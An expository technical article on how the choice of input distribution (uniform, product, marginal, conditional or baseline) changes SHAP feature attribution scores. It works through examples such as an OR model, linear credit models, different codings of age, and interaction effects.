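# Input distributions in expected-value feature attributions: the uniform assumption and its alternatives

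## How an expected-value explanation uses an input distribution

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its share in the output. The number is positive if the feature's value raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a bank whose classifier rejects a loan applicant who is 18 years old, works as a plumber, has an income of 70,000 and lives in Harlem. A feature attribution for this decision lists one number for each feature, such as age, income and location.

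The standard attributions for tabular data are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based them on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. Computing SHAP scores means working out, for one group of features after another, the model's average output when only the features in that group are known. These averages require a probability distribution over inputs, and many papers use the uniform distribution, under which every possible input is equally likely. How much that assumption matters depends on where the distribution enters the calculation.

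### From a model to a value function

Let the model be a function $f$ of $n$ features, indexed by $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. It outputs a single number, such as a risk score, the probability of a class, or a label of 0 or 1. The explained input $x$ is the input whose prediction we want to explain.

Shapley's rule needs to know what each group of players would earn without the others. A model doesn't come with that information, since it accepts only complete inputs, and nobody can feed a loan classifier an income and nothing else. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, put it, models "are not coalitional games by default", and somebody has to turn them into one. The usual way is to fix the features in a subset $S$ to their values in $x$, fill in the rest with values from some reference distribution, and average the model's output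 over the fillings:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, Y_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $(x_S, Y_{\bar S})$ is the composite input with $x$'s values on $S$ and random values elsewhere. The function $v$ is the value function (game theorists call it the characteristic function), and the reference distribution is the distribution the random values come from.

When $S$ contains every feature, nothing remains to average over, so $v(N) = f(x)$. When $S$ is empty, $v(\emptyset)$ is the base value, the model's expected output before anything is known about the input. SHAP scores divide the difference between $f(x)$ and the base value among the features.

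(There is a way to avoid the reference distribution, which is to retrain the model on each subset of features and see what it predicts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this in 2009. It requires the original training data and learning algorithm, and the resulting numbers describe a whole collection of models instead of the one in use. They dropped it a year later.)

### A worked example: 1 OR 1

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates its replacement method with a model that has two binary features and outputs $x_1$ OR $x_2$. The explained input is $(1,1)$, so the output is 1. The reference distribution is uniform, so the inputs $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability 1/4.

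Three of these four inputs give 1, so the base value is $v(\emptyset) = 3/4$. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 for either value of feature 2, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. Similarly, $v(\{2\}) = 1$. Fixing both features at 1 gives $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 1$.

The explanation must divide the rise from 3/4 to 1 between the two features. Earlier general-purpose methods masked one feature at a time and recorded the change in the output. Here, masking either feature leaves the output at 1 because the other is still present, so these methods wrongly treat both features as irrelevant to a result that depends on them.

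The Shapley value avoids this by adding the features one by one, in every possible order. In the order 1, 2, adding feature 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 and adding feature 2 does not change it, so feature 1 gets 1/4 and feature 2 gets 0. In the order 2, 1, these values are swapped. Each feature's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 1/8.

For $n$ features there are $n!$ orders. Writing $P_i^\pi$ for the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the order $\pi$, the score of feature $i$ is

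$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

Many orders put the same set of features ahead of $i$. A given set $S$ comes before $i$ in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them: arrange the members of $S$, place $i$, then arrange the rest. Grouping the orders in this way turns the permutation form into the subset form, which is the version most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

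In the OR example, the subsets without feature 1 are $\emptyset$ and $\{2\}$, each with weight 1/2, and the sum is $\frac12(1-\frac34) + \frac12(1-1) = \frac18$ as before. Bertossi's loan applicant has seven recorded features, so the term for adding salary to location alone has weight $1!\,5!/7! = 1/42$.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also derive 1/8 in a different way, using the interaction between the two redundant features. Each feature alone raises the expected output by 1/4, but together they also raise it by 1/4, not by 1/2. Štrumbelj and Kononenko attribute the difference of $-1/4$ to the interaction and divide it equally between the features. Adding half of the interaction to each feature's individual effect of 1/4 gives 1/8.

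### What the axioms settle

The usual argument for dividing credit this way is a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. It concerns value functions with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, which a model's base value will usually violate, but the repair is trivial. As *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out, subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ from every $v(S)$ leaves all the differences in the formula unchanged. With that adjustment the four axioms are:

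- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if adding $i$ and adding $j$ have the same effect on every subset that contains neither, then $i$ and $j$ get the same score.
- Dummy: if adding $i$ never changes the value of any subset, $i$ gets 0.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short proof. It starts with a simple game whose value is $c$ if every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ never change the value, so they get 0 by the dummy axiom. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get $c/|T|$ each by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity fixes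 the scores for the whole function. In the OR example, the games have values of 1/4 for feature 1, 1/4 for feature 2, and $-1/4$ for the pair, which are the interaction terms again. Feature 1 therefore gets $1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms still determine the Shapley value of any given game $v$ when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting $v$'s own subgames. Additivity therefore doesn't have to rely on comparisons with games unrelated to the model being explained.

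So once $v$ is on the table, the scores follow. But none of the four axioms bears on how to get $v$ from a model, and so none of them favours one reference distribution over another. Lundberg and Lee's own uniqueness theorem has the same condition attached: it holds for a given way of translating "these features are present" into an input for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list a series of methods that all use Shapley's formula on the same attribution problem and get very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is a bit strong, since the theorem is still true of each method separately. What it can't do is choose between them. (The axioms are also statements about $v$ and not about $f$, and under some distributions a feature that the model ignores entirely can get a non-zero score.)

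### Subset weights and input probabilities

Two different kinds of randomness go into a SHAP score, and it is easy to run them together because both can be "uniform".

The Shapley formula averages over all orders of the features with equal probability, which determines the subset weights. With three features, the subsets that can precede a given feature have weights 1/3 (the empty set), 1/6 (each of the two single features) and 1/3 (the pair). These weights depend only on the number of features, $n$. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The randomness here is in who belongs to the coalition, and Shapley's games have no inputs and therefore no input distribution.

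The user chooses the reference distribution, which $v$ uses to fill in the features that are not in $S$. Replacing uniform inputs with another distribution changes the numbers $v(S)$ but not the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory for dividing credit, can use the same $v$ but gives every subset equal weight (1/4 each with three features).

The separation is easiest to see in the sampling procedure that Štrumbelj and Kononenko propose for models with too many features for exact calculation. To estimate the score of feature $i$:

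1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random input $y$ from the feature space.
3. Build two composite inputs. Both take $x$'s values for the features that precede $i$ and $y$'s values for those that follow; one has $x$'s value for $i$ itself, the other has $y$'s.
4. Record the difference between the model's two outputs, repeat many times, and average.

Only step 2 involves the uniform assumption. Someone who would rather draw $y$ from a table of past customers can do so without touching step 1. (This swap works as long as the distribution of the filled-in values does not depend on the values already fixed. If it does, step 2 needs more than a single draw of $y$.)

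*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found the same separation across 26 explanation methods. It classifies each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises the results, and notes that these choices can be combined freely. In this classification, the 2010 method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, Quantitative Input Influence (from algorithmic transparency research) and KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator) all explain the prediction and summarise the results with the Shapley value. They differ in the distribution used for missing features, which is uniform in the 2010 method, a product of the features' separate distributions in Quantitative Input Influence, and the joint distribution of the missing features in KernelSHAP.

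### The distributions on offer

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) puts the remaining question bluntly: "average with respect to which distribution?" The main answers in the literature are these:

- Uniform distribution: every point of the feature space has the same probability, which also makes the features independent.
- Product distribution: each feature varies independently of the others, with its own probabilities.
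- Marginal expectation: the unfixed features take values from their joint distribution in the data, whatever the fixed values are.
- Conditional expectation: the unfixed features take values from their distribution in the data given the fixed values.
- Baseline: a single reference input supplies all the unfixed values.

A baseline can be treated as an input distribution with all its probability on one point. In practice, the data distribution (the distribution of inputs the model receives in use) is known only through a sample, so software averages over a finite background sample.

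When features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, so the marginal and conditional expectations are equal, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes. A paper that assumes uniform inputs therefore doesn't need to specify which one it uses. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, defined SHAP scores with the conditional expectation. Because it is hard to compute, they offered independence as an optional simplifying assumption, under which it equals the marginal expectation.

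According to Chen and colleagues, the marginal and conditional versions are by far the most common among practitioners. They suggest that uniform and product distributions are less popular because both treat all features as independent, which is a strong assumption about real data.

### The total also depends on the distribution

It would be natural to think of the reference distribution as affecting only how the features split a fixed amount of credit. But the amount isn't fixed. In any order, the successive changes in expected output start at the base value and end at $f(x)$, so the scores always satisfy

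$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\emptyset)$$

and $v(\emptyset)$ is an average over the reference distribution. The OR model at $(1,1)$ shows how far this can go. The prediction is 1 in every row below:

| Reference distribution | Base value | Total to share | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Data in which both features are always equal, half the time 0 and half the time 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
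| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Baseline (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from uniform inputs to the baseline $(0,0)$ quadruples both scores. The baseline $(1,0)$ leaves no difference to explain, because that input already gets the output 1. A score of 1/8 therefore means little without the base value it is measured from, and readers can meaningfully compare the sizes of scores between two studies only if the reference distributions are comparable.

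The split can also change while the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey use the model $x_1 x_2$, again at $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first feature is already at its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. The total is 1 in both cases. Marginal and conditional expectations from the same data distribution can likewise differ only in the split, because with no features fixed they are the same average and so have the same base value.

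Under uniform inputs, the base value of a model that outputs 0 or 1 is the fraction of all possible inputs that the model accepts. For $n$ binary features, Bertossi gives the number of accepted inputs as $2^n\big(f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i\big)$, which for the OR model is $4 \times (1 - 1/4) = 3$. This count includes inputs that may never occur. Suppose a classifier has 20 binary features and accepts an input only if all of them are 1. Under uniform inputs, its base value is about one in a million, so the attributions for the accepted input sum to almost exactly 1. If nine in ten of the inputs in actual use are all ones, the base value under the data distribution is 0.9, and the attributions for the same input sum to 0.1.

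## Why uniform inputs are assumed

Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced uniform inputs to feature attribution in their 2010 method, which aimed to explain any classifier's predictions using only its inputs and outputs. A uniform average suits that aim because it needs only the model and a list of the values each feature can take.

The book chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing Shapley values into machine learning, and dates the wide adoption of these values to Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper and software. Because that software averages over a background sample, most practitioners no longer use uniform inputs. The uniform assumption has lasted longer in theoretical work, where people make it for different reasons.

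### Equal interest in every value

In the 2010 definition, each feature $j$ has a finite set $A_j$ of possible values, and every way of filling in the unfixed features has the same weight:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\prod_{j \notin S}|A_j|}\sum_{y_{\bar S}} f(x_S, y_{\bar S})$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify the uniform distribution by saying that with it they "make no assumption about the prior relevance of individual feature values" and so are "equally interested in each feature value's contribution".

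A good argument for assuming uniform inputs is that an explanation meant to describe the model arguably shouldn't change when only the customers change. Suppose two banks use the same classifier and receive the same application. If each bank averages over its own customers, the applicant may get two different explanations of the same decision. Averaging over uniform inputs gives both banks the same scores. It also gives rare values as much weight as common ones. If a classifier rejects everybody from one small postcode, this affects only a small share of real cases, but a uniform average counts that postcode as heavily as a large one.

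This argument for assuming uniform inputs depends on what the user wants to know, so accepting it doesn't require believing that all inputs are equally common. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to know why this applicant did worse than other applicants, because the uniform average doesn't describe them.

### The 2010 sampling algorithm

The exact calculation has two sums with exponentially many terms, one over subsets of features and one over fillings. The sampling algorithm estimates both at once by drawing a random feature order and a random complete input $y$ for each sample.

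Each order fixes a different set $S$, so the features left to fill also differ. Štrumbelj and Kononenko handle this by drawing a value for every feature, then overwriting the ones in $S$ with values from the explained input. This counts each filling once for every combination of overwritten values. The number of combinations is the same for every filling, so the average is unaffected.

The OR model at $(1,1)$ has two feature orders and four inputs, which make eight equally likely draws. For feature 1, the two outputs differ in only one of these draws, when feature 1 comes first and $y = (0,0)$. The algorithm then compares $f(1,0) = 1$ with $f(0,0) = 0$. The average difference over all eight draws is therefore 1/8, which matches the exact attribution.

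How many draws does a larger model need? The average of $m$ draws has an approximately normal error with variance $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single draw. Keeping the error below $e$ at a given confidence level therefore takes

$$m = \frac{Z^2\sigma^2}{e^2}$$

draws, with $Z \approx 2.58$ for 99% confidence. Each draw is a difference between two outputs in $[0,1]$, so it lies between $-1$ and $1$ and its variance is at most 1. For an error below 0.01 this gives roughly 66,000 draws; Štrumbelj and Kononenko put it at about 65,000 per feature. The size of the feature space doesn't enter the formula at all.

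The worst case, a variance of 1, is pessimistic because it would require half the draws to be $-1$ and the other half to be $1$. In the OR example the variance is 7/64, so about 7,300 draws are enough. Across 23 data sets and eight types of model, the largest variance Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured for any feature was 0.44, which corresponds to about 29,000 draws. In their tests on synthetic data, around a thousand draws per feature gave a reasonably small error.

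The algorithm gives no reason to prefer uniform inputs to other independent ones. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) restates it for any distribution under which the features are independent. The features must be independent because the algorithm discards the values drawn for $S$, which is harmless only if those values carry no information about the other features. The 2013 formulas require only independence, but the worked examples also use uniform inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the method as assuming both.

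### Averages as counts

Theorists have a different reason. They often study Boolean classifiers, in which every feature is 0 or 1 and the output is 0 (reject) or 1 (accept). Bertossi (2020), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, gives each of the $2^n$ possible inputs probability $1/2^n$. Every $v(S)$, like the base value, is then a share of accepted inputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{\text{number of accepted inputs that agree with } x \text{ on } S}{2^{\,n-|S|}}$$

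When inputs are uniformly distributed, computing a Boolean classifier's expected value amounts to counting the inputs it maps to 1. Counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula is a well-studied problem called model counting, so theorists can apply known results about it to SHAP scores.

*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier for conference papers as an example. The classifier has four yes/no features: follows guidelines, deep theoretical result, new framework and nice applications. It accepts a paper that follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. It therefore accepts 5 of the 16 possible papers, so the base value is 5/16. It accepts 3 of the 8 possible papers with a new framework, so fixing that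 feature at "yes" raises the expected output to 3/8. Continuing like this for a paper with all four qualities gives a score of 0.43 for following the guidelines, 0.14 for the deep result and 0.06 for each of the others.

Equal weights simplify the work further because all subsets of size $k$ have the same divisor, $2^{n-k}$, so their counts can be added up and divided once. To score a feature, Arenas and colleagues need only the number of accepted inputs that agree with $x$ on exactly $\ell$ of the other features, for each $\ell$, counted once with the feature fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0.

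Arenas and colleagues start with the uniform distribution "to ease the presentation", without claiming that real inputs are uniform. Later in the same paper, they extend their algorithm to product distributions. Counting accepted inputs no longer works there, because one accepted input can be more probable than another. They replace the counts with probability-weighted sums, which they compute gate by gate through the circuit that represents the classifier.

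The uniform case is the better one to study when proving that a computation is hard. The uniform distribution is the product distribution in which every probability is 1/2, so any algorithm that handles all product distributions must also handle this one, and the general problem is at least as hard. Assuming uniform inputs can also allow more precise results. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) identifies the exact complexity class of computing SHAP scores for ensembles of decision trees under uniform inputs, but gives only upper and lower bounds for product distributions in general.

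### What uniform inputs suffice for

A more recent group of papers comes from logic-based explainability, which looks for sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, acknowledges that SHAP scores can use other distributions but writes that for his purposes "it suffices to consider solely a uniform input distribution". Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, repeat the sentence. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call their definition of expected values "standard" and don't name a distribution for their examples, but their calculations use the uniform distribution. In one example, the features have two, two and three possible values, which makes 12 inputs, and the base value of 17/12 is the sum of the model's outputs over those inputs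 divided by 12.

Whether uniform inputs suffice depends on the claim. The main negative claim in these papers is that even exact SHAP scores can mislead, and one example with a single model, explained input and distribution is enough to establish it. The definition of SHAP scores allows uniform inputs, so a uniform example is fair evidence that the definition alone doesn't prevent misleading scores.

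The examples with uniform inputs don't show how often SHAP scores mislead, or whether they mislead under other distributions. Marques-Silva and colleagues nevertheless say the results call into question the conclusions of thousands of papers that build on SHAP. To support that claim, one would have to show that the scores also mislead under the distributions those papers used.

### Independence and bounded ranges

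Using uniform inputs involves several assumptions, although it looks like assuming nothing. The most obvious is that the features are independent. One of the data sets in the 2010 paper describes the people aboard the Titanic by class (first, second, third or crew), age (adult or child) and sex. Under uniform inputs, half of these people are children and one in eight is a child in the crew, although the data contain no child crew members.

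Bertossi concedes that one can call the uniform distribution unrealistic, and gives the example of a bank client who is no older than 20 and has an overdraft above $50 million. If both facts are yes/no features, uniform inputs give this combination a probability of 1/4. Bertossi's remedy is to rule it out and spread the probability evenly over the other three combinations, which get 1/3 each. The two features are then no longer independent, because a client of 20 or under never has such an overdraft, while an older client has one with probability 1/2. The distribution is still uniform over the permitted inputs, but the shortcuts that rely on independence no longer apply.

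A uniform distribution also needs limits, because no probability distribution can give equal weight to every positive number. Someone therefore has to choose a maximum for a feature such as income. The 2010 definition allows only finitely many values per feature, though the sampling algorithm also accepts continuous features. The 2013 paper assumes every feature lies between 0 and 1, and Marques-Silva and colleagues reduce real-valued features to finitely many values.

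The effect of the limits is easy to see in a linear model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that feature $i$, with coefficient $\beta_i$, gets the score

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

and under a uniform distribution $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ is the midpoint of the range. Their example is the model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$ with both features between $-1$ and 1. At the input $(\tfrac12, \tfrac13)$ the scores are 1 and $-1$. If $x_1$ had a range of 0 to 1 instead, its score would be 0, and with a range of 0 to 2 it would be $-1$. The model and the input are the same each time.

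The range assumed for a feature can determine whether it counts for or against somebody. Suppose a linear credit score rises with income and an applicant earns 70,000. If incomes are assumed to run from 0 to 100,000, the applicant is above the midpoint and income gets a positive attribution. If the range is extended to 200,000 to include one rich customer, the same income gets a negative attribution.

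### One age, several codings

Scores under uniform inputs also depend on how a feature is recorded. Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone aged 65 or over and 0 for everyone else, and we want to explain its output for a 70-year-old. Only age affects the output, so its score is 1 minus the base value.

If every whole age from 18 to 100 is equally likely, then 36 of the 83 possible ages give an output of 1. The base value is 0.43 and the score is 0.57. If the form records age in three bands (18–39, 40–64 and 65–100), one band in three gives an output of 1, and the score is 0.67. Other ways of recording age give other scores:

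| How age is recorded | Base value | Score of age |
|---|---|---|
| Whole years, 18 to 100 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Whole years, 18 to 120 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Logarithm of age, 18 to 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three bands: 18–39, 40–64, 65–100 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Six bands: 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64, 65 and over | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| "65 or over", yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All six versions make the same decision about every person, but the highest score is nearly twice the lowest. The ranking of features can also change. Suppose the model adds 1 point from age 65 and 1.2 points for smoking, a yes/no feature. For a 70-year-old smoker, smoking scores 0.6, which ranks it above age if the form records whole years but below age if it records the three bands.

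With uniform inputs, changing a feature's units does not change its attribution as long as the limits are converted along with the values, because equal steps on one scale are equal steps on the other. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property affine scale invariance and list it as one that attributions should have. For example, temperature should get the same attribution whether the model uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. Bands and logarithms change the scores because they stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

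The same problem arises in philosophy with the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The classical objection is that the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. A book of unknown colour has a 1/2 probability of being red if the possibilities are red and not red, but 1/3 if they are red, blue and black. For continuous quantities, the answer depends on which quantity is treated as uniform. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, the chance that a side is no longer than half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are. Grouping ages into bands is like changing the list of colours, and using the logarithm of age is like measuring the cubes by volume instead of length.

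Štrumbelj and Kononenko partly answer this objection because they justify uniform inputs by equal interest in every value, not by ignorance, as the principle of indifference does. Equal interest can't be mistaken in the way a probability can. But it still depends on how the values are divided. For example, equal interest in every year of age isn't equal interest in every age band when the bands differ in width.

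A better defence is that the model's input format determines which values to average over. If a classifier accepts only three age bands, it can't distinguish ages within a band, and an average over the three bands describes the model as built. The score is then well defined. However, even when two models classify every person identically, their scores are comparable only if both record their features in the same way.

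The objection also applies to Boolean features. There is only one way to list 0 and 1, but somebody first has to choose how to turn age into Boolean features. A common method uses one yes/no feature for each band. Three bands then give eight combinations, only three of which describe a possible person; the other five put a person in no band or in several. The feature for "65–100" is "yes" in half of the eight, so its score is 0.50, whereas a single three-valued feature would get 0.67.

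The bands would need probabilities proportional to the years they cover (22/83, 25/83 and 36/83) for the three-band version to agree with the version in whole years. The base value is then 36/83 again and the score returns to 0.57, but the distribution over bands is no longer uniform. Population probabilities also give the same score under each coding. If a fifth of applicants are 65 or over, the base value is 0.2 and age scores 0.8 in every row of the table.

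## Independent features with unequal probabilities

A product distribution gives each feature its own probabilities but keeps the features independent. Suppose half of a clinic's patients take a drug and 5% have kidney disease. A product distribution uses those two percentages and assumes that patients with kidney disease take the drug as often as everyone else. A uniform distribution would set both percentages to 50%. Because the features are independent under both distributions, marginal and conditional expectations still agree, and any difference in the scores comes only from the unequal probabilities.

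### Linear models: the mean replaces the midpoint

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formula for a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ with independent features gives feature $i$ the score $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a short proof. When we fix the features in $S$, the expected output is $b$, plus $\beta_j x_j$ for each fixed feature, plus $\beta_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ for each of the others. Adding feature $i$ replaces one term and leaves the rest alone:

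$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

This difference is the same for every $S$, and the Shapley weights sum to 1, so averaging over subsets returns the same number. Lundberg and Lee state the same formula. (They give the base value as $b$, which is right only if the terms $\beta_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ sum to zero. In general it is $b + \sum_j \beta_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$.)

In a linear model, a feature's score depends on its distribution only through the mean. Assuming uniform inputs therefore changes the score little if the midpoint of the feature's range is close to its mean. For skewed quantities, the midpoint and the mean can be far apart.

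In an invented example, a linear credit model adds one point for every 10,000 of income. Applicants' incomes range from 0 to 1,000,000 with a mean of 60,000, and the applicant whose score is being explained earns 90,000.

| Reference distribution | Average income | Score of income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' actual incomes | 60,000 | +3 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1,000,000 | 500,000 | −41 |

The applicant earns 50% more than the average applicant, but under uniform inputs their income counts heavily against them. The sign of the income attribution flips for everyone who earns between 60,000 and 500,000.

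The ranking of features can change too. Suppose the model also adds two points for each year in the current job, applicants' years range from 0 to 40 with a mean of 8, and this applicant has 12. Job years then score +8 with the actual mean and −16 with uniform inputs, whose mean is the midpoint, 20. Job years therefore have a larger score than income with the actual means (8 to 3) but a smaller one in absolute value with uniform inputs (16 to 41).

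Changing the input distribution does not affect comparisons between applicants on the same feature, because the difference between two people's scores is $\beta_i(x_i - x_i')$, which does not depend on the mean. Switching to uniform inputs lowers everyone's income score by 44 points, so an auditor who sorts applicants by how much income helped them gets the same order either way. Changing the background sample also preserves this order. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background data changes the distribution that SHAP approximates; in a linear model, this shifts everyone's scores for a given feature by the same amount.

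A feature at its mean scores zero, however large its coefficient. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person of average height and weight, for whom both features score zero when the baseline is the mean. Sundararajan and Najmi show with a similar example that making a feature more influential can lower its score. They compare the models $\sqrt{x} + y$ and $x + y$, where $x$ is 1, 2 or 3, $y$ is 1 or 2, and all six inputs are equally likely. The second model rises faster in $x$ over this range. But at the input $(2,2)$ the score of $x$ falls from about 0.03 to 0, because 2 is the average of $x$ while $\sqrt{2}$ is slightly above the average of $\sqrt{x}$. The inputs in this example are uniform, so assuming uniform inputs doesn't prevent the problem.

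In a linear model, the score is also the amount by which the output would drop if we reset the feature to its mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses this in an experiment with loan data, in which hypothetical applicants try to lower their predicted risk of default by resetting their highest-ranked features to the mean, one at a time. With uniform inputs, the score would instead be the drop from resetting the feature to the midpoint of its range, which in the income example is 500,000.

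Most of this also holds for any model that sums functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. The score of feature $i$ is then $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, which depends only on that feature's own distribution. If the model multiplies features together, a feature's score also depends on the distributions of the features it is multiplied by.

### Products: one feature's mean affects another's score

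The simplest model with such a product is $f(x) = x_1x_2$. If the features are independent with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the value function is

$$v(\emptyset) = \mu_1\mu_2,\quad v(\{1\}) = x_1\mu_2,\quad v(\{2\}) = \mu_1x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1x_2$$

Feature 1 comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its score is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,\mu_2(x_1-\mu_1) + \tfrac12\,x_2(x_1-\mu_1)$$

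Writing $x_2$ as $\mu_2 + (x_2-\mu_2)$ and collecting terms gives

$$\phi_1 = \mu_2(x_1-\mu_1) + \tfrac12(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same with the indices swapped. The score of feature 1 now depends on the mean of feature 2.

The formula also covers single baselines such as $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, because a baseline's coordinates are its means.

### Main effects and interactions

The two terms in $\phi_1$ come from a standard tool in statistics, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It splits a function into a constant, a part for each feature, a part for each pair of features, and so on. For two features:

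$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$$

The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average output. The main effect $f_1$ is the change in the expected output when we learn $x_1$ and nothing else, which is $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The interaction $f_{12}$ is whatever the other parts leave over. For the product these parts are

- $f_\emptyset = \mu_1\mu_2$
- $f_1 = \mu_2(x_1-\mu_1)$
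- $f_2 = \mu_1(x_2-\mu_2)$
- $f_{12} = (x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$

With independent features, every part except the constant averages to zero over each of its own features. The parts are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* shows that a SHAP score is the feature's main effect, plus half of each interaction with one other feature, plus a third of each interaction among three features, and so on:

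$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac13\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

The interaction of $-1/4$ in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's OR example is $f_{12}$ at $(1,1)$ under uniform inputs. This way of dividing credit works for any value function, but the parts can be read as main effects and interactions in the statistical sense only if the averages are taken over independent features.

How much of $x_1x_2$ is interaction? Textbooks often use a product to represent an interaction, but *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that it is a pure interaction only if the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Otherwise, the main effects account for part of it. The size of that part depends on the distribution, as the formulas show for two yes/no features at $(1,1)$:

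| Probability of a 1 (feature 1, feature 2) | Base value | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Interaction | Score of 1 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (uniform) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.855 |

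The model and its output of 1 are the same in every row. When ones are rare, learning that one feature is 1 hardly raises the expected product, because the other is probably 0. Almost all of the rise comes from learning that both are 1. The interaction nearly vanishes when ones are common, although the main effects are 0.09 in both cases.

Real models usually combine products with linear terms. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work out the parts for $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2$. With independent features, the main effect of feature 1 is

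$$f_1 = (\beta_1 + \beta_{12}\,\mu_2)(x_1 - \mu_1)$$

The slope of feature 1's main effect therefore depends on the mean of feature 2, which can reverse the slope's sign if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_{12}$ have opposite signs.

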